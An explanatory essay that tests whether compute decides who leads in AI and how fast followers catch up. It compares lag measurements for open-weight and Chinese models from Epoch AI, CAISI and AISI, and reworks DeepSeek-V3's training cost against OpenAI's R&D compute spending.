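# How much compute it takes to lead in AI, and how much to catch up

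## The claim that leading takes more compute than following

Compute is the computing work needed to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), hours of chip time or money. The first developer to reach a new AI capability usually uses far more compute than those that reach it later. Some observers conclude that compute determines who leads in AI but not who can match the leader a year later. If they are right, a government can keep a rival from leading by restricting the rival's supply of chips, but cannot keep it far behind for long.

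Part of the disagreement comes from people comparing different quantities, so the terms need definitions. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability any model has shown by a given date. The *leader* is the first developer to reach a capability, a *follower* is one that reaches it later, and the *lag* is the time between the two.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in large text collections. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks such as mathematics problems. The *final training run* produces the released model. Before it, developers use compute for experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models generate) and models that they never release. *R&D compute* includes all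 of this and the final run. Running the finished model takes *inference compute*, so a developer with many customers needs a lot of it.

AI developers spend most of their compute budget on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A *compute gap* (the leader's compute divided by the follower's at the same date) therefore means little unless we know whether it compares final training runs, R&D compute or total compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei objected to commentators comparing the reported cost of one training run at the Chinese developer DeepSeek with the billions that American companies spend overall.

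### Two claims in one

Amodei's company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes one of the strongest cases for compute in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. The paper argues that talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Better algorithms get more out of compute but cannot replace it. Developers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a lead in chips grows into a lead in algorithms.

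Anthropic is an interested party. It competes with the Chinese developers it writes about, and it campaigns for tighter export controls on chips. Even so, it grants that Chinese models are not far behind, and puts this down to talent, to loopholes in the controls and to copying from the outputs of American models. If governments closed off the loopholes and the copying, it thinks, the American lead might settle at 12 to 24 months. So Anthropic's argument already contains two claims that one can test separately:

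- The *leadership claim*: nobody leads without the most compute, or close to it.
- The *catch-up claim*: a developer with much less compute can match today's frontier within about a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find some support for both in data on 809 language models: higher training compute accounts for most of the performance of the top models, while the compute needed for a fixed, lower level of performance has dropped a great deal. (Their drop is evidence that catching up gets cheaper. Whether it gets cheap enough within a year is a further question.)

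Either claim could be true without the other. If only the leadership claim is true, poorer developers lack the compute to take the lead or even to get within a year of it. If only the catch-up claim is true, a small laboratory with a good idea might take the lead. Both could also be false, for instance if followers are behind because they don't know a secret method that they can't get with more money or chips.

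Some of the claim's terms need defining. A factor of ten is a workable reading of "much less", since Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. "Today's frontier" is a fixed target, so a developer that meets it on time every year still remains a year behind. "Match" has to mean training one's own model. If downloading counted, the claim would be too easy to satisfy, because anyone can get the capabilities of an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters the developer has made public, within hours. A follower may still learn from what the leader publishes and use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

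### When compute is binding

Compute is *binding* for a goal if a developer without enough of it cannot reach the goal in the stated time by any other means. The leadership claim is that compute is binding for leading, and the catch-up claim is that it is not binding for matching today's frontier within a year.

The definition is meant to be falsifiable. Anthropic's phrase about insufficient compute is hard to test because it specifies no amount. When a developer with few chips does well, a defender of the phrase can always answer that the chips were sufficient. Amodei's reading of DeepSeek comes close to this, though it may well be right. He guessed that the company's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and concluded that it was not substantially more constrained than they were. Fixing the goal, the shortfall and the period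 before looking at the result avoids this problem. For example, the goal could be to match the best current model on a named set of tests, with a shortfall of nine tenths of the leader's R&D compute and a period of twelve months. If even one developer succeeds under those conditions, compute was not binding for that goal.

A follower's failure to catch up is weaker evidence than a success, because the follower may have lacked experienced researchers or good data as well as chips, in which case nobody can tell which shortage caused the failure. The claim that compute is the binding constraint gains support only as well-staffed followers, free to try anything other than more compute, keep failing.

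Epoch AI lists three ways in which a developer with little compute can get more out of it: invent better methods faster than the leader does, replicate the leader's methods, or use the leader's models, mainly by training on their outputs. Only invention gives the follower a chance of overtaking, because the other two mostly help it reach a level the leader has already reached. Each of the three narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both adopt the same method and gain equally from it, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

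The stated time matters as much as the amount of compute, because too little compute can keep a developer from reaching a goal in one year but not in three. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes restrictions on a rival's chips as a delay, not a permanent ceiling, for some kinds of capability.

### The access effect and the performance effect

How could both claims be true together? The usual explanation comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a working paper that the three published in 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Their model has two conversions in it. A developer invests a sum of money $i$, and hardware turns the money into an amount of compute $b$:

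$$b = f_h(i)$$

Here $f_h$ is the price performance of hardware, that is, how many operations the money buys. Algorithms then turn the compute into performance $p$, such as accuracy on a test:

$$p = f_a(b)$$

Substituting one function into the other gives performance as a function of money, $p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$. Pilz and colleagues call $f_c$ compute efficiency. It rises over time because chips deliver more operations per dollar and because *algorithmic progress* (better methods and data) lets the same compute produce a more capable model. So the same investment $i$ yields higher performance $p$ next year than this year.

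A rise in efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance for every developer, including the leader. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) introduced both concepts for training data.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with image recognition. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold, or nearly fourfold a year. They name two causes. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold over the four years, and hardware price performance doubled every two years, a fourfold gain. Together these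 make about 160-fold, which roughly accounts for the fall. How quickly the cost falls for language models is more contested.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz illustrate how a capability spreads by imagining three actors with very different budgets: a large investor, a company that spends moderately and an individual. As efficiency rises, the large investor is the first to reach some "Capability X". The company reaches it after efficiency rises further, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large investor has newer capabilities that nobody else has. Heim and Pilz call the time before many others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period".

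### An invented example

Suppose a model's score on a test rises by 10 points each time its developer spends ten times as much. A leader spends $100 million and a follower spends $10 million. Then both gain access to a better training method, which lets them achieve with $1 what used to take $10.

| | Spending | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $100 million | 80 | 90 |
| Follower | $10 million | 70 | 80 |

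The cost of reaching a score of 80 has dropped from $100 million to $10 million, which the follower can afford. This is the access effect. The leader spends the same amount as before but now scores 90 instead of 80, which is the performance effect. The same gain produced both effects. The follower has reached the leader's old score but is still as far behind the leader as before.

The table doesn't settle the catch-up claim, which depends on how the *catch-up rate* compares with the size of the compute gap. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed, already reached capability falls in a year. If the tenfold gain took a year to arrive, the follower is a year behind and the claim holds, but if it took three years, the two effects are the same and the claim is false.

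The example also borrows three simplifications that Pilz and colleagues relax later in their paper: budgets stay constant, everyone gets the efficiency gain at once, and nobody has access to a model that someone else trained. In practice, leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. Amodei's explanation is that when a method halves the cost of a given result, companies spend the saving on a smarter model because they value it so highly. If the leader in the table had also raised its spending tenfold, it would have reached 100 and doubled its margin. Leaders also keep some of their methods secret, which favours them too. Access to other developers' models helps the follower, who can rent the leader's model, download an open-weight one or, in the worst case, steal the leader's parameters.

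### Ceilings and winner-takes-all effects

Pilz and colleagues describe two circumstances that break the tidy picture of a leader who stays ahead while capabilities spread.

One is a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have little left to gain. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice control that has to recognise a fixed list of commands does not get more useful when its model learns rare words. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else. If the invented example had a ceiling of 85, the leader would stop at 85 after the first gain, while the follower would reach 80 and then draw level after a second gain.

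How much of AI is like this? Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that a good deal of it may be. They compared a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that spends a constant $1,000, and measured both by *loss*, the error a model makes in predicting text. Loss falls as a power of effective compute $C$ (compute after counting efficiency gains) towards a floor, so the difference between the two developers is

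$$\Delta L = A\,C_{\text{small}}^{-\alpha} - A\,C_{\text{large}}^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Efficiency gains keep raising $C$ even for the developer on $1,000, both terms shrink towards zero, and the gap first widens and then closes.

The same three researchers have since qualified this in a paper with two co-authors (Fogelson and colleagues). They prove that the gap closes in the long run on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, given a mild condition on the shape of the curve, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow. They illustrate the difference with two programmers, who may be using the same models. One checks an AI system's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the cheaper model eventually serves about as well. The other wants to hand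 over the longest task the system can manage. Task length has no obvious limit, so the bigger spender keeps its advantage. Whether a follower has matched the frontier therefore depends partly on the measure used, and the long-run result does not settle what happens within twelve months.

Winner-takes-all effects let a leader keep its market position even after it loses its edge in performance. It may have built its model into products that customers find hard to leave, as Google did when it put its chatbot into its search engine and office software, or it may have used early profits to reach a scale that smaller rivals cannot match. The leadership and catch-up claims are about capability, not market share, so these effects matter to them only indirectly, because a company that keeps its customers can also afford the next round of chips.

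### The order of the steps

To judge the two claims for a particular developer or country, one needs several quantities, and some of them depend on others:

1. Measure the lag, on tests that are far from their ceiling.
2. Add up the compute that leader and follower have spent, keeping final runs apart from R&D compute.
3. Estimate the catch-up rate.
4. Estimate what the follower takes from the leader, whether by learning from published and visible results or by training on the outputs of the leader's models.
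5. Convert the compute gap into a delay, using the catch-up rate and allowing for what the follower takes, and compare this delay with the measured lag.
6. Check the leadership claim on its own evidence, by looking for developers that took the lead with much less compute than their rivals, and for developers that had the most compute and did not lead.

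## Measuring how far a follower is behind

A follower's lag is the time between a leader first reaching a certain score on a test and the follower reaching the same score. Most published measurements compare open-weight models with *closed models*, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service.

Epoch AI publishes the scores and release dates needed to try this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Closed models therefore passed 151.6 in mid-November, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

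As a shortcut, many reports name an older closed model of about the same strength and count from its release. For Kimi K2.6, that model could be GPT-5, which gives a lag of eight and a half months instead of five, because the top closed score barely moved between August and mid-November. This method can therefore overstate the lag by up to the length of time the older model stayed unbeaten.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts the stricter rule into a formula. For an open-weight model that comes out on date $D$ with score $S$,

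$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

where $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model scored $S$ or more.

### Why months and points can disagree

On a chart of scores against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between leader and follower, and the gap in points is the vertical distance. If the leader gains $v$ points every month, the two are tied together:

$$\text{gap in points} = v \times \text{lag in months}$$

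But $v$ changes. Suppose the leader gains 1 point a month and the follower is 8 months behind, or 8 points. If the leader then speeds up to 3 points a month and the follower gets to within 4 months, the lag halves but the gap grows to 12 points.

A single release can also widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. In June 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis. According to yaroslavvb, that matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Without Fable 5, the gap in points would have been smaller, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months.

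The reverse happens near a ceiling. If the leader is stuck at 97% and the follower rises from 90% to 92%, the gap in points shrinks, but the lag may grow because the leader passed 92% long ago. Newspapers often report vertical gaps like this. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models were 9% behind American ones in May and 6% in June, after 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% by October, a record low. Such averages depend heavily on which tests they include. In the Exame article, GLM-5.2 scores 81 against 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks in a computer terminal, but 13 against 26 on long programming tasks.

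The catch-up claim sets a time limit, so testing it requires measuring the lag in months. The gap in points matters more to a customer choosing between the two models today.

### General capability: three months, four months or eight

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the ECI many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

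That rule is generous to open-weight models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher. For example, OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and scores 147.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B came out that July and scores 145.8. Each model's uncertainty range is about ten points wide, so under the 5% rule Qwen3 probably counts as matching o3 after three months. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than o3, at 148.2, but came out nine months after it.

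Epoch AI's earlier measurement, published in October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, averaged from January 2023. There is only weak evidence that the lag is growing. The new average uses five months of data, and its 90% confidence interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the old value. Points from different editions of the index also don't compare well. In October 2025 Epoch likened 7 points to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but in the 2026 edition these two models are less than 3 points apart.

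The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, arrived at a longer lag in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026). It borrowed a method from school testing, in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

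CAISI fitted its scores for AI models to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

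By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The eight-month estimate is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results.

### Public and private questions

Two of CAISI's benchmarks were held out, so developers could not have trained on the questions. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%. But on all three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher.

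In *How far behind are open models*, Håvard Tveit Ihle (2026) looked for the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. He set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 of these measurements, smoothed over time, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

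This is probably because developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Distillation may add to these narrow gains. Epoch says its own index has the same weakness and that its four-month estimate may therefore be too short. Tveit Ihle suggests, while calling it speculation, that the lag on real work is even longer, because private tests also resemble the kind of task developers train for.

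Some of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes, though:

- People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service. They rent the open-weight model from a third party, whose version sometimes performs slightly worse, and this lengthens the lag.
- OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the ARC tests have been exposed through developers' services. Both leaks help closed models, so they also lengthen the lag on private tests.
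- Private tests tend to be newer and harder. All three benchmarks in Tveit Ihle's reasoning category, where the lag is longest, are private, so his data cannot separate the kind of skill from the secrecy of the questions.

CAISI's results support the last point. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did much worse than Opus 4.6 (32% against 46%) on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as public. Even the best model was far from a perfect score on it, as on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

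Tveit Ihle's data have gaps because few benchmarks test every important model. For each threshold, he had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge whether some untested model would probably have crossed it first, and he overruled some of its rejections. Developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. Reassuringly, the public and private tests, which share no questions, show nearly the same trend. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

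His lags measure how long a gap lasted before a new open-weight model closed it, so they leave out every threshold that only closed models have crossed. The catch-up claim is about how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. If leaders have just made an unusually large jump, the measured lag stays short until followers either repeat the jump or visibly fail to.

### Cyber skills

Governments measure hacking more closely than any other AI skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on it since 2023. Its first public analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. That was down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

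The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. The shorter lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technically minded novice, and eight require more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier.

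The longer lag comes from simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI regards these networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

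The AISI figures are also a real example of the lag in months and the gap in points moving differently. In April 2026, shortly before AISI measured a shorter lag than in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 earned 21%.

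Other cyber measurements fall within AISI's range. A study that rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete found that Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, according to a summary in Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 452*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry (October 2026), reports on a separate cyber version of Epoch's index. The top open-weight model on that index was Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, which scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

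News reports have repeatedly overgeneralized these results. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented AISI's 4 to 7 months as the gap between Chinese and American AI as a whole, although AISI says its estimate can't be used to infer other capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described Epoch's cyber result as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the index covers only cyber skills, and the 6 to 7 months are counted back to an earlier frontier of closed models, not to Opus 5.5.

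There is also no fixed rule for converting a general lag into a cyber lag. Epoch found a longer lag in cyber skills than in general capability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which it judged equal to a model from February 2026 in cyber skills and to one from December 2025 overall.

### Dates, countries and the age of a test

A public lag runs from release to release, but a developer may finish a model long before it releases it. If the leader holds a finished model back for $h_L$ months and the follower holds its own back for $h_F$ months, then

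$$\text{lag between completion dates} = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_F$$

The gap between release dates is off by the difference between how long the leader and the follower each wait to release a model. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the leader is three months further ahead than the release dates suggest. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons, and that its index misses those models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April, which hints at the length of its delay. Kimi K2.5 was 13 months behind o3 counting from the announcement and 9 months behind counting from the release, though OpenAI may have improved o3 in between.

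The measured lag also depends on who counts as the follower. Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba has kept its Qwen3-Max closed. CAISI compares countries, while Epoch and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. When Tveit Ihle repeated his analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, he found almost the same lags for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, Chinese models were notably further behind than open-weight models in general. The best Chinese model, open or closed, is the right follower for questions about export controls, while the best open-weight model from any country is the right one for questions about who could misuse a capability.

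Both old and new tests can distort the measured lag. On old tests, the leaders have no room left to show their advantage. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, every model scored 95% or more on all three mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one of them. An index of recent, hard tests avoids that problem, but yaroslavvb points out that models from 2023 then crowd together near the bottom, in an order that is mostly noise, so the index is of little use for measuring lags in those years. A new test may also make the follower look closer than it is, because its model came out later than the closed model it has to match, and its developer may have trained it for a kind of task that had become fashionable in the meantime. Even two good general indexes can show different trends. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post on GreaterWrong, redrew a chart of lags with Epoch's index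 in place of Artificial Analysis's and got a noticeably different curve. The steep fall at the end of the original chart may come from the way Artificial Analysis averages its scores.

Finally, a tester has to decide how much inference compute a model may use per question. Models read and write in *tokens*, short pieces of text, and using more of them takes more compute. The Hindustan Times article *China is having another AI moment* cites a study by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and colleagues in which a DeepSeek model needed 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get practically the same result. The two would look equal on a test without a token limit. CAISI caps the tokens for its longer tasks, which may be one reason its estimates of the lag tend to be long.

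### One model, eleven answers

GLM-5.2 is the best-measured follower of 2026. Z.ai announced it on 13 June and published its parameters on 16 June. Its lag depends on whom one asks:

| Measure | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis exam in office work, in the Hindustan Times | Ahead of GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Under 2 |
| Z.ai's own claim for coding, in CAISI | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and 4.8 | 2 or less |
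| Artificial Analysis index, in yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| Artificial Analysis index, in the Hindustan Times | A Western model of February 2026 | About 4 |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| PortBench, CAISI | Well below Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | More than 4 |
| All benchmarks, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
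| Simulated networks, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |
| WeirdML, in the Hindustan Times | Private machine-learning tasks | About 7 |
| SimpleBench, in the Hindustan Times | Private trick questions | 12 |

At least one of the shortest lags comes from a test the developer could not have trained on. Artificial Analysis published its office-work exam a few days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2 did better on it than a closed model that was two months old. Z.ai's claim about coding is harder to believe. CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, about the same as OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini and far below the 60% of Opus 4.6.

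An average over the table would not mean much, because several rows reuse the same tests and the rest measure different things. The best guides are AISI and CAISI, which ran their own tests with stated methods and put GLM-5.2 between 4 and 7 months behind. Only SimpleBench puts it a full year behind. Taken at face value, these results support half of the catch-up claim, that followers reach most of a known frontier within twelve months. Checking the other half, that they do so with much less compute, requires knowing how much each side used.

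### Figures from late 2026

There are fewer measurements after GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but well behind the leading American models. That gap is in points, and converting it into months would require a history of the leaders' scores. In September Epoch tested whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from 60 photographs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind on this test, on which the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. The October cyber result also showed a lag of about seven months. Both results are for narrow skills, so they don't show that the general lag has grown beyond the spring's four months.

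A longer figure began to circulate in late November, when Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and reasoned that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation would lengthen the gap. The nine-month figure is a projection, not a measurement of how long a follower took to match a leader's earlier score.

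The same article reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. This 18-point gap is twice the 9 points between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, but part of the increase comes from a change in how the index is measured. In the weeks before the comparison, Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

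## Adding up what leaders and followers spend on compute

Lags of four to eight months support the catch-up claim only if the followers also used much less compute than the leaders. Whether they did depends on which compute is counted. A developer's yearly total covers final training runs (including post-training), experiments, failed and unreleased runs, generating synthetic data, and serving users. Everything except serving is R&D compute. Many experiments use small models. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, recalls that the team tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

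The most complete spending figures available are for OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion in total on cloud compute in 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which implies roughly $8 billion for each.

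The most common mistake, which Amodei objected to, is comparing the cost of a follower's final training run with a leader's whole budget. The $5.6 million DeepSeek spent on the final run for its V3 model is about 1/900 of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and about 1/90 of what OpenAI spent on final runs that year. Even the second comparison is between one model and a year's worth of models.

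### DeepSeek-V3, from parameters to dollars

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough detail to rework the $5.6 million from scratch. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only some of them, in this case 37 billion. In pretraining, DeepSeek put 14.8 trillion tokens through the model. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about six operations: one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ tokens, the compute is

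$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Anyone who enters all 671 billion parameters by mistake gets a result 18 times too high.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips and needed 180,000 hours of chip time for each trillion tokens. It priced an hour at $2.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
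| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Do the hours fit the FLOP? Spread over the pretraining hours, $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP comes to 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 35% of the H800's theoretical peak in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek used a faster 8-bit format for much of the work, and 343 trillion is 23% of the peak that Denain and Wu use for that format. Both rates are normal for a large training run, so the hours look believable. (All the inputs come from DeepSeek, so this tests whether its figures are consistent, not whether they are true.)

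DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million excludes all earlier research, including experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. That earlier work included testing the main parts of the design on a previous model, DeepSeek-V2. It also included training a model in the R1 series, from which V3 learned to reason during post-training. The $5.6 million also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users, and the $2 is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

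The V3 training run used 2,048 chips for just under two months. If DeepSeek had the 50,000 chips that Amodei mentioned, the run used about 4% of them, and less than 1% of the chip-hours they could supply in a year.

Press reports in November 2025 put the cost of training one Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 2.3 million chip-hours, a little less than V3 took. Like the V3 figure, it doesn't measure what the developer spent on working out how to build the model.

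### The share of R&D compute that goes into final runs

Outsiders can rarely see a follower's R&D budget. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both also publish most of their models, which let Denain and Wu estimate the cost of the final runs separately and compare the two. They converted each model's training compute into dollars with

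$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu didn't know the utilisation or the price, so they drew 50,000 random combinations and looked at the spread of results. Utilisation in pretraining mostly fell between 15% and 35%, and the price mostly between $1.50 and $3. Where a developer hadn't disclosed enough to pin down a model's FLOP, they drew that at random too. They also matched each period of spending with the models that came out a quarter later, because a developer pays for the compute before the release.

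DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the formula because its cost is known. With the 8-bit peak and the middle values of both ranges (23% and $2.12), the formula gives $5.6 million, the same as DeepSeek's total. Other values within the ranges give estimates from $2.6 million to $12 million, so the estimate for any single model is rough.

In the table below, the first three rows come from the study, and the rest is arithmetic on them.

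| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Spent on final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| OpenAI's R&D compute ÷ the follower's | | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI's final runs ÷ the follower's | | 15 | 18 |
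| OpenAI's R&D compute ÷ the follower's final runs | | about 160 | about 190 |

The mistaken comparison in the bottom row makes the gap look 4 to 8 times larger than the gap in R&D compute. The correct gaps are still large, and they are probably underestimates for any single date, because the two periods covered by the Chinese figures run into 2025, when OpenAI was spending far more than in 2024.

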